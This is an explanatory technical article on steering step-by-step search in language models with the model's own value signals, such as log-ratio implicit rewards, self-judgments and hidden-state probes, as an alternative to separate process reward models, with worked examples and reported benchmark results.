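# Steering step-by-step search with a language model's own value signal instead of a separate reward model

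## Step-by-step search and the score that steers it

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. By default it writes a single solution, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Step-by-step search spends more computation on the same problem. The model proposes several next steps, a scoring rule rates the resulting partial solutions, and the search program continues those with the highest scores. The scores usually come from a second network trained only for that purpose. Such a network is expensive to build, which raises the question of whether the model that writes the steps can supply a usable score itself, through its stated judgments, the probabilities it assigns to its own words, its internal activations, or an estimate it learned in training.

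### States, steps and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The *policy* is the language model when it generates next steps. A *state* is the problem plus everything written so far, also called a partial solution or prefix. A *step* is the unit that search adds at a time. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) ends a step at every line break, while *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) allows steps as short as one token and as long as a structured segment of text.

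The *value* of a state, written $V(s)$, is the probability that the policy, continuing from $s$, reaches a correct result. It depends on the policy as well as the state, since a strong model can succeed from a state where a weak one fails. If we know the right answer, we can estimate $V(s)$ by running several *rollouts*, in which the policy finishes the solution from $s$, and taking the fraction that succeed.

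An invented example is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are not multiples of 3. The answer is 3367. Suppose the policy starts its solution in one of two ways, equally often.

- State A: "All the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050. Subtract the multiples of 3."
- State B: "Add them in order: 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 4 = 7, 7 + 5 = 12."

Six of the eight rollouts from A reach 3367, as do two of the eight from B, so the estimated values are 0.75 and 0.25. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.15, which is small enough to rank two states this far apart but too large to rank close ones reliably. Separating a value of 0.75 from one of 0.65 by two standard errors takes about 170 rollouts from each state.

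The *advantage* of a step is the value of the state it leads to minus the value of the state it starts from. Here the bare problem has a value of 0.5, the average of its two openings, so the step to A has an advantage of +0.25 and the step to B has an advantage of −0.25.

### Where search uses the score

When a system faces a new problem, it does not have the correct answer. It can still run rollouts, but it cannot grade them against that answer, so it needs another score.

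In *best-of-N*, the policy writes N complete solutions and the program keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 4, the solutions might end in 3367, 3267, 3367 and 3333. The program uses the score only after all the solutions are written, so the score doesn't affect what the policy writes. Best-of-N is the simple baseline that any step-by-step search has to beat, though it isn't strictly a step-by-step search itself.

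*Beam search* applies the score after every step. The program samples a few continuations from each state it holds, scores all the new states together, and keeps a fixed number of them. Say it keeps two and samples two continuations from each. A and B both survive the opening round. The next round produces four states:

- A1: "There are 33 multiples of 3, and they add up to 1683."
- A2: "There are 34 multiples of 3."
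- B1: "12 + 7 = 19, 19 + 8 = 27."
- B2: "12 + 6 = 18."

Only a subtraction remains after A1, so any sensible score keeps it. The search has one other place to fill, and it permanently discards the candidates that don't get it. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that once a search has pruned every state that leads to a correct solution, no later computation can recover that solution.

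Beam search also compares steps that start from different states. Setlur and colleagues give a case where one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20, yet ranking by value keeps the harmful step because it started from a more promising state. They propose adding a measure of advantage to the score.

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), a method from computer Go, keeps all the states in a tree and decides where to look next. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe four phases. The program walks down the tree from the problem (selection), adds a new step from the policy (expansion), obtains a score for the new state by playing the solution out (simulation), and folds that score into the running average of every state above it (backpropagation). Many versions skip the playing out and use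 a learned estimate of value. At each fork, the standard selection rule takes the step $a$ with the largest

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q$ is the average score found so far beyond that step, $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts visits to the step, and $c$ sets the appetite for exploration. If A's scores average 0.7, B's average 0.3, B has had four visits and $c$ is 1, the rule keeps sending the search to A until A has had fifteen visits, and then it tries B again. A survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, gives 16 to 128 rollouts and a depth of 8 to 20 steps as typical for mathematics, so one problem can call for a great many scores.

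### Correct so far, likely to succeed, right at the end

The second place in the beam goes to either A2 or B1. A2 miscounts the multiples of 3 below 100, of which there are 33, while B1 contains no error. But a policy continuing from A2 may well notice the miscount if it goes on to list the multiples, whereas one continuing from B1 still has more than sixty additions to get right. If rollouts estimate the value of A2 at 0.35 and B1 at 0.25, a score for value keeps A2, even though a score for correctness would keep B1.

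For steering search, value is a better score than the correctness of the steps. Hariri and colleagues observe that value is the optimal score when a search commits to one state and returns a single completion from it. Setlur and colleagues note that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to the answer. Scoring steps for correctness has other uses, such as showing a reader where an argument breaks. A correct final answer doesn't show that the steps were correct, because two errors can cancel and a solution can reach the right answer, such as 3367, by bad reasoning.

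Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that the distinction changes which scorer looks best. They trained scorers on step labels from humans, a language-model judge and rollouts. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a solution, human labels gave an average F1 (a combined measure of catching errors and passing clean solutions) of 56.5, the judge's labels 46.5 and rollout labels 40.1. The human set was less than a third the size of the others. When the same scorers picked the best of eight answers, the order reversed, with 65.9% for rollout labels, 65.3% for the judge's and 64.9% for human ones. That one-point spread is weak evidence for ranking them, and a plain majority vote among the eight answers beat all three with 66.2%.

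### Process reward models and what they cost

A *process reward model* (PRM) is a separate network used only to score each intermediate step, while an *outcome reward model* scores just the finished solution. Strictly, a PRM measures whether the solution is correct so far, but many PRMs learn from rollouts and so estimate something closer to value.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) give the classic example in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They paid people to mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They then fine-tuned GPT-4 to predict the label after each step, and multiplied the step probabilities to score the whole solution. Using this score to choose among many sampled solutions, they solved 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

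Human labels of this kind are slow and expensive to gather, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with labels computed from rollouts. A second model, the completer, finishes the solution eight times from each step. The step's soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the known answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. On the invented problem, A and B would get soft labels of 0.75 and 0.25 but the same hard label, 1, so a PRM trained on hard labels would learn nothing about which to prefer. The method still requires the final answer to every training problem.

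It also needs a lot of computing. Zhang and colleagues started from about 500,000 problems, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight completions per step. If each solution has ten steps and all of them get labels, that is 240 to 320 million completions. In *SPRM*, Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) estimate that 32 rollouts from a model with four billion parameters take 393 trillion arithmetic operations, compared with 12.3 trillion for one pass over the solution. According to *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), the labels are noisy and depend heavily on which policy does the rollouts. PRMs also need computing after training. *GLIDE* (2026) lists among their drawbacks the additional inference they require whenever a search runs, along with their need for task-specific data.

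### Signals from the policy itself

An *own value signal* is any state score derived from the policy's words, probabilities or activations, or from a value estimate trained with the policy. Some of these scores need much more outside help than others.

| Signal | How to obtain it | Correctness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stated judgment | Ask the model to grade the state, and read its reply or the probability it gives to "yes" | None |
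| Token probabilities | Average the log probability, or a related measure of certainty, over the text | None |
| Hidden states | Train a small predictor, a *probe*, on the frozen model's activations | Yes, as a rule |
| Log-ratio score | Subtract the log probability of the text under a reference model from that under the trained policy | Yes, in training the policy |
| Critic or value head | Use the value estimator trained alongside the policy in some kinds of reinforcement learning | Yes, as rewards for finished attempts |
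| Same weights trained to judge | Train the policy to grade solutions as well as write them | Usually |

The signals in the label-free rows take little extra compute. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) obtained a judgment by adding a prompt of about 20 tokens to a finished solution and generating one more token. One of their scores, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to a positive verdict on its own solution. They still used some labels to tune a scaling parameter on a tenth of the data. Token probabilities take even less compute because the model already calculates them as it writes, but *GLIDE* cautions that they largely reflect local confidence and can fail on fluent falsehoods. Whether they carry any information about value depends on how the policy was trained.

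Probes clearly rely on supervision. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes labels that come from known answers, an external model acting as judge, or repeated samples of the probed model's own answers. Even with repeated samples, someone still has to check the answers against the truth.

The log-ratio score needs labels that are easier to collect. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports that a model trained only on whether finished answers were right yields a score for every step, and that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further gain. This signal avoids training a second network, but the search must still run one, the reference model.

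Training the policy to judge is the category that covers the widest range of methods. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) includes methods in which a model learns from its own evaluations, and reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can also give a model some ability to score steps like a PRM. This makes the table's categories less distinct, because a policy that learned from millions of checked answers may owe its stated judgments to those checks, even if nobody trained it to judge. Using the policy's own signal therefore removes the need for a separate network, and often for step labels, but still depends on much of the outside supervision.

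### Ranking rival states of one problem

A common measure of a score is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC can mislead badly when the successes and failures come from different problems. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, imagine an easy question and a hard one, with ten responses each. Nine responses to the easy question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. One response to the hard question is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses, but 0.5 within either question, because the responses to each question are tied.

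Search always compares attempts at the same problem, such as A1, A2, B1 and B2, so a score that recognises the problem as easy adds the same amount to each of them. Search therefore needs *within-question discrimination*, the ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at a single problem. A score can be well calibrated, meaning that answers scored at 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and still lack this ability. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four confidence scores on nine models and four benchmarks, using each to weight a vote among sampled answers. The best calibrated score by one standard measure was a stated yes-or-no verdict, but it ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only 52.2% of same-question pairs. With ten samples, it saved 10% of the computation that an unweighted vote needed for equal accuracy. P(True) ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly and saved 46%.

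Best-of-N and beam search use only the order of the scores. MCTS adds the score to an exploration bonus, so the size of the gaps between scores also matters, but a wrong order still sends the search to the wrong branch.

Most such measurements concern finished answers, which are easy to mark right or wrong. An unfinished state has to be marked using rollouts or the outcome of that one attempt. Zhou and colleagues tested measures of token certainty on five models and found that evidence of a question's difficulty is available early in a response, while the weaker evidence that separates right from wrong responses is concentrated near the end. A step-by-step search therefore has to choose between partial responses before most of that weaker evidence is available.

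## Theory: what a model's probabilities say about value

The log-ratio score has the most mathematical support of the model's own value signals. Training that rewards good answers raises the probability of some steps and lowers that of others. If the training reaches its optimum, the size of each shift equals how much the step changes the state's value. Anyone with the models from before and after training could then compute values from the two models' probabilities, without a value network. The mathematics is sound, but it does not settle which policy's value the score measures or what is being valued.

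### From a penalised reward to a value function

Let $r(y)$ be the reward for a finished answer $y$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A policy $\pi$ that maximised this reward alone could drift towards any odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for leaving a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood before this training. The policy then maximises

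$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference. The best policy for this objective has a known form. It multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, a right answer gains a factor of 2.7 over a wrong one. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gains a factor of about 22,000.

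A search needs scores for partial solutions, so consider a state $s$. The probability that the best policy $\pi^*$ writes $s$ is the sum of its probabilities for all the answers that begin with $s$. Up to the rescaling, that sum is the reference's probability of writing $s$ times the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference's completions of $s$. Give this average a name by defining

$$V(s)=\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid s\right].$$

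Now let a step $a$ lead from $s$ to $s'$. Dividing the probability of $s'$ by the probability of $s$ gives the probability of the step, and taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=V(s')-V(s).$$

The left side is the log-ratio score of the step, and the right side is its advantage under this $V$. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same relation token by token and also allows rewards along the way, which add a term $r(s,a)$ on the right.

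Along a path from the problem $s_0$ to a state $s_t$, every value in between enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}=V(s_t)-V(s_0).$$

All branches from one problem share the same $V(s_0)$, so beam search can rank them by their summed log-ratios and get the same order as ranking by $V$. The sums can't be compared across problems, because each starts from zero however hard the problem is, but search never compares branches from different problems.

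Suppose a problem has two possible first steps. The reference policy takes each with probability 0.5, the trained policy takes them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 1. The log-ratios are $\log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$ and $\log(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$, so the first state is worth 1.39 more than the second. If the search extends the first state with a step whose probability fell from 0.6 to 0.3 in training, that step adds $\log(0.3/0.6) = -0.69$. The total is −0.22, which is still higher than the other branch's −0.92.

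### A soft value is not a success rate

The quantity $V$ is a *soft value*, and it differs from the probability of success. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the reference succeeds from $s$ with probability $p$, then

$$V(s)=\beta\log\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 1$, success rates of 0.2 and 0.6 become soft values of 0.30 and 0.71. With $\beta = 0.05$, they become 0.92 and 0.97. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* proves that the soft value lies between the average reward of the reference's completions and the best reward among them, approaching the average as $\beta$ grows and the best as $\beta$ shrinks. The average corresponds to Math-Shepherd's soft label, and the best reward corresponds to its hard label.

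With a binary reward, this distortion does little harm to beam search, because $V$ rises with $p$ at every $\beta$ and the order of the states doesn't change. Monte Carlo tree search is affected more because it also uses the size of the gaps between states, and when $\beta$ is 0.05, a gap of 0.4 in success rate shrinks to about 0.05 in soft value. The formula also uses the reference policy's success rate, whereas the search continues with the trained policy. From the two states in the example, an optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ would succeed 40% and 80% of the time, compared with 20% and 60% for the reference policy, so the order again stays the same.

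When rewards are graded, soft values can rank states differently from average rewards. Suppose one state always leads to an answer worth 0.5, while another leads to an answer worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise to an answer worth 0. The average rewards are 0.5 and 0.4, but with $\beta = 1$ the soft values are 0.50 and 0.52, so the second state ranks higher by soft value. This matters for models trained on human preferences, where rewards are graded.

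Papers don't always distinguish the two kinds of value. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for value signals in a model's activations, defines value as the success rate of a fixed model but uses the soft-optimal equations to explain why such a signal might exist. It presents this explanation as motivation and states that it is not a proof. A log-ratio score did poorly in the paper's guided-search test.

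### Every policy is optimal for some reward

The derivation assumes that the policy is optimal for the reward we care about. This strong assumption can't be tested by checking the equations, because every language model satisfies them for some reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove this, and *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) restates it with the same qualification, "under some reward". For any policy and any reference, if we define the reward of each answer as $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, the policy is optimal by construction. For example, a model trained to write in rhyme has log-ratios with a valid $V$, but that $V$ predicts whether the answer will rhyme.

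In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the two soft values would have to differ by 1.39 if $\beta = 1$. But if the reward is 0 or 1, every soft value lies between 0 and 1, so a gap that large is impossible. With $\beta = 1$, the policy is therefore optimal for some other reward, but not for correctness scored as 0 or 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ the gap halves to 0.69, which would fit success rates of 0.87 and 0.10, for example.

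Actual training usually mixes correctness with format, tone and length, and stops well before any optimum. One response is to train the model explicitly to make its probabilities reflect value. *ShiQ* (2025) treats a model's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities, as estimates of future reward, and uses a loss that penalises violations of the equation linking each state to the next. In principle, minimising the simplest such loss would lead to the optimal policy, but *ShiQ* finds it inadequate for language models and modifies it. Other training methods don't enforce this equation, so experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting model's log-ratios track success.

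### Preference training and a beam search

Rafailov and colleagues apply the argument to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. Its loss is small when the summed log-ratio of the preferred answer is much larger than that of the rejected one. Both answers start from the same prompt, so $V(s_0)$ cancels. DPO therefore trains the log-ratio directly as a reward, although it compares only whole answers.

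To test whether the score also identifies the right tokens, they planted two errors in a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer: a salary of 250k instead of 38k, and a "management position" instead of an entry-level one. The token scores singled out both errors and were largely unchanged for the rest of the summary. This is a single hand-made case, and they call for a larger study.

They use the same algebra to show that a search maximising the sum of the reward, the reference model's log probability and the value of the last state also maximises, up to a constant, the log probability of the text under the trained policy. Plain beam search for likely text under that policy is therefore already guided by the reward. It differs slightly from ranking by log-ratio, because it also favours text that is likely under the reference model.

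Rafailov and colleagues tested this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. They used 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping five beams instead of one raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. If the score had been the true value of a summary, a wider search should not have made the summaries worse. They attribute the fall to over-optimisation, in which a harder search finds more outputs that the learned score overrates.

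In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) used DPO log-ratios to prune unfinished responses. Their method starts several responses, keeps those with the highest weighted sum of log-ratios, and branches again from them. With equal computation, it won about 60% of comparisons with best-of-N on most datasets and 65% on TutorEval, a set of tutoring questions. The researchers also found that ordinary reward models, which learn from complete responses, gave the first third of a response scores that were only weakly related to their scores for the whole response. These results are good evidence that log-ratios carry usable information about unfinished responses, but weaker evidence that a model can guide search with its own value signal, because the method can use any available DPO model to guide a different policy.

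### Learning from right and wrong answers

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* applies the idea to correctness instead of preference. It defines the reward of a whole answer as its log-ratio and fits that reward to labels for right and wrong answers. It then scores each step by the log-ratio summed up to that step. The result is called an *implicit PRM*.

Its main proposition is that the summed log-ratio of a prefix equals the soft value of the whole-answer log-ratio. The proof needs only the fact that each model's probabilities add up to one, which makes the reference's average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over all completions of a prefix equal to $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the prefix itself. The proposition therefore holds for any two language models, however they were trained. It guarantees that the prefix score is consistent with the whole-answer score. How well either score tracks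 correctness depends on how accurate the whole-answer score is across every completion the reference might write, most of which never appeared in training. A small $\beta$ makes errors in that score matter more, because high-scoring completions dominate a soft value. With the $\beta$ of 0.05 used in the experiments, a completion whose score is 0.5 too high counts about 22,000 times as much as it should.

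The scorer nevertheless worked well on finished answers. Its training set held 33,000 mathematics problems, each with eight solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the test, it chose the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers to each of 500 MATH problems, using answers from three different policies. Averaged over these settings, the DPO-trained scorer reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 47.8% for a Math-Shepherd PRM trained on the same data and 39.1% for single answers. A variant trained with an ordinary classification loss reached 48.4%, and Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times as much computation to develop. The plain log probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no extra training, reached 45.8%. They gave more than half of the DPO-trained scorer's gain over single answers, though the model had already been through preference training.

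The same experiments also provide the clearest evidence against the optimality premise. A policy that is optimal for a reward for correct answers should solve at least as many problems as the model it started from. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of the test problems by itself, but 25.8% after the DPO training and 28.6% after the classification training. The only variant that improved as a policy, to 46.6%, was the worst at scoring. Getting both good steps and good scores would require keeping the old model to write steps and using the new one to score them, but a model's own value signal is supposed to make a second network unnecessary.

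A model can rank answers well but rarely generate correct ones, because the log-ratio measures change relative to the reference model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a log-ratio score can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while the probability of generating a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor. If the reference model almost never succeeds, the trained model may almost never succeed either. They confirmed this on the task of finding Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network once. Their trained model ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly but generated no valid cycles.

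That explains a lack of skill better than a loss of it. A likely cause of the loss is that DPO rewards only the difference between two answers, so the probabilities of both can fall as long as that of the rejected answer falls further. The lost probability goes to other text. Rafailov and colleagues show that in a common set-up, where the reference model is first trained to imitate the preferred answers, the average probability of those answers has to fall.

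### A reward inside ordinary next-token training

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that a model trained only to predict the next token already contains a reward function, which they call the *endogenous reward*. Their argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which is a way to infer the reward an expert is pursuing from the expert's behavior. One version looks for a function $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward of adding token $a$ in state $s$, that makes the expert's text as likely as possible if a writer picks tokens in proportion to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$. Next-token training looks for logits that make the training text as likely as possible under the same kind of rule. The two problems are identical, so the logits are a valid $Q$. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) also treats a pretrained model's logits as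 an implicit $Q$-function.

From $Q$, Li and colleagues recover a reward for each token:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\alpha\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+V_Q(s)-V_Q(s'),\qquad V_Q(s)=\alpha\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Summing the endogenous reward over a complete answer cancels the values again, leaving $\alpha$ times the log probability of the answer plus a constant for the problem. Ranking finished answers by this reward is therefore the same as ranking them by log probability, a familiar method for which the theory gives a new justification. The method has a known bias towards short answers, because each further token can only lower the total.

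For unfinished answers the situation is worse. The value of the current state, $V_Q(s')$, no longer cancels, and next-token training doesn't determine it. Adding 100 to every logit in a state changes none of the model's predictions, yet raises $V_Q$ there by 100. Rafailov and colleagues point out this freedom and warn that the values along a text may not be smooth. Search wants the value of an unfinished state, and that is exactly the quantity the training objective leaves open. (The log-ratio score escapes this problem, because it uses only probabilities.)

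The claim also requires the training text to come from a near-optimal expert, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states explicitly. Li and colleagues bound how far the model's preferences between two answers can be from the expert's. The distance, which never exceeds 1, is at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log probability. For an answer of 1,000 tokens with $\alpha = 1$, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.002, which means that every token's probability is within about 0.2% of the expert's. And if the "expert" is the open web, its preferences aren't the ones we want. Li and colleagues observe that responses that are frequent in the training data receive higher rewards. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, call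 this *mimetic bias*: the signal measures how likely a text is, not whether its logic holds. Their remedy is to sample several solutions and learn from those that pass a check on the result, which reintroduces outside supervision.

Li and colleagues report that the endogenous reward beat prompted judges in their tests and could also beat explicitly trained reward models. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) got much less favourable results in an independent comparison on mathematics, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, where they used this reward to pick among 64 answers from each of four small policies. On 500 MATH problems, the picks were right 38.8%, 57.6%, 10.0% and 27.0% of the time, compared with averages of 33.2%, 60.8%, 10.7% and 27.5% for single answers from the same policies. Selection helped the first policy but not the other three, though sampling settings may have differed between the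 two sets of figures.

The theory also applies to self-assessment. Li and colleagues note that asking a model whether an answer is correct, and taking the probability of "yes", is a special case in which the question becomes part of the prompt and the answer is one token long. P(True) is one such score. The length penalty disappears, and the near-expert assumption is now about how well the training text answered questions about correctness.

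### Why wording misleads the score

Several papers, including *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), had reported that log-ratio rewards work poorly on unfamiliar data. To find the cause, Razin and colleagues compared the log-ratio with a *reward head*, a single linear layer that maps the network's final hidden state to a number. They trained both scorers from the same network, on the same pairs and with the same loss, so only the way of reading out the reward differed.

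A reward head and a log-ratio reward generalize differently from a training update to an answer the model hasn't seen. With a reward head, the new answer gains reward if its hidden state is more similar to that of the preferred answer than to that of the rejected one. Hidden states encode much of a text's meaning, so the update carries over to other phrasings. With a log-ratio, the effect of each training answer on the new one is a sum over all pairs of their token positions, and each term depends on whether the tokens match. Having hidden states similar to the preferred answer's raises the new answer's reward where the tokens match, but can lower it where the tokens differ and either would fit in the other's place, because probabilities add up to one and raising one token's probability can lower that of its alternatives. Training a model to prefer "There are 33 multiples of 3" can thus lower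 the reward of "There are thirty-three multiples of 3".

In a simplified setting with fixed hidden states and one-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that the log-ratio's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 0.5 throughout training, while a reward head can succeed if the hidden states are well organised. They then let the hidden states change and trained four small models to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing with it. Both kinds of scorer were perfect on the wordings used in training. On paraphrases, the reward head was still perfect, but the log-ratio was right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

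Results on realistic data were more mixed. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over six models with one to eight billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Reward head | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 0.971 | 0.972 |
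| Mathematics | Mathematics, different wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The log-ratio did as well as the reward head on familiar mathematics and better when scorers trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code. Its accuracy fell to chance when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. Razin and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap. Neither removing the reference model from the log-ratio nor training the reward head on the hidden states of intermediate tokens closed it.

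How well the log-ratio works for search depends on where the candidate steps come from. A policy that scores its own samples, in the format it trained on, is closest to the fourth row of the table, where the log-ratio does well. But rival steps often express the same idea in different words, and a score that is sensitive to wording will rank them differently anyway. All these tests used complete answers rather than single steps. They are evidence against the log-ratio as a way to read out the reward, but they don't show that the network lacks the relevant knowledge, since the better scorer used the same network's hidden states.

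### Whole answers in training, prefixes in search

Gao and colleagues raise an objection specific to partial solutions. Training on final outcomes constrains only the total log-ratio of an answer, not how that total is divided among the steps. Suppose a correct answer has two steps and training pushes its total to 2. The steps could score 2 and 0, or 5 and −3, and the loss would be the same. A beam search that ranks answers after the first step would therefore use a score of either 2 or 5, and which one it used might determine whether it kept the answer.

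This is compatible with the proposition that every prefix score is an exact soft value. According to the proposition, the rewards of all possible completions determine the prefix score. But training covers only a few completions of each problem, and the rewards the network implicitly assigns to the rest depend on whatever patterns it has learned. Gao and colleagues suspect that these patterns include formatting habits that happen to accompany success.

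Their repair keeps the log-ratio but trains it on prefixes. After each token $t$ they divide the summed log-ratio by the number of tokens so far,

$$\bar v(t)=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)},$$

and train this score to predict whether the answer will turn out right. Every prefix of a successful answer gets the label 1 and every prefix of a failed one gets 0. The method thus treats an answer as one rollout from each of its prefixes, a noisy but unbiased sample of value. With unfiltered samples the score, squashed to lie between 0 and 1, would estimate the policy's success rate. Gao and colleagues instead train on balanced pairs of right and wrong answers and add a margin that pushes the two groups apart, so the score ranks prefixes without giving a calibrated probability.

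They compared the repaired scorer with the original implicit PRM and with Q-RM, a separate reward model that learns token-level values from preference data. The best-of-N figures are average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, and the ProcessBench figures are F1 scores for finding the first wrong step.

| Model | Best-of-N: original | Best-of-N: repaired | Best-of-N: Q-RM | ProcessBench: original | ProcessBench: repaired | ProcessBench: Q-RM |
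|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 27.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 19.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

Training on prefixes made the model much better at locating errors but only slightly better at choosing finished answers. This would be expected if the original method had learned whole answers well but constrained prefixes only loosely. Part of the gain may also come from less reliance on format, since the ProcessBench solutions differ in format from the training samples, which label their steps with tags such as "ASSESS" and "VERIFY". Giving more weight to later prefixes improved the selection of finished answers, while giving more weight to earlier ones improved error-finding.

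ProcessBench measures whether the steps so far are correct, but search needs the chance of success. Gao and colleagues tested that more directly on Qwen3-0.6B. They cut solutions to MATH problems at random points, took the five likeliest next tokens at each cut, and completed the solution once from each. Over 2,500 such branches, the prefix score predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.64, though some of that may reflect differences in difficulty between problems. The change in score from the one new token had a correlation of only 0.02 with the outcome. A correlation near zero is unsurprising, because a single token seldom decides a solution and a single completion is a noisy measure. Steps of a sentence or more might do better. Still, even a log-ratio trained for the purpose has not yet been shown to distinguish between next moves from the same state, which is the comparison that search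 makes most often.

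## Probing experiments: value read from hidden states

When Razin and colleagues trained two scorers on the same network, the one that used its hidden states handled changes in wording better than the one that used its token probabilities. Hidden states are the vectors, usually a few thousand numbers long, that the network computes for every token at every layer. A search already computes them, so a probe that turns them into a score adds very little computation. The main concern is that such a probe may detect only hard problems, rather than bad attempts.

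### How a probe learns value

To train a probe, researchers let the model attempt many problems, save the hidden states at chosen points, and check the final answers. They then fit a small predictor to these data while the language model stays frozen. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, and other probes are small neural networks. The simplest approach is to label every saved point with the final outcome of its attempt. Rollouts from each point give a more precise training target but take far more compute.

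*Temporal-difference* (TD) learning needs only one attempt per problem, but it compares neighbouring states. If $V(s_t)$ is the probe's prediction after token $t$ and $r$ is the final reward, the errors are

$$\delta_t = V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1}) \quad\text{along the way, and}\quad r-V(s_T)\quad\text{at the end.}$$

Suppose the predictions at three successive points are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, and the answer is right, which counts as an outcome of 1. If we ignore the discount factor, which is very close to 1, the errors are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4. Training moves each prediction towards the next, and the last one towards the outcome, so over many attempts information about success spreads back to earlier states.

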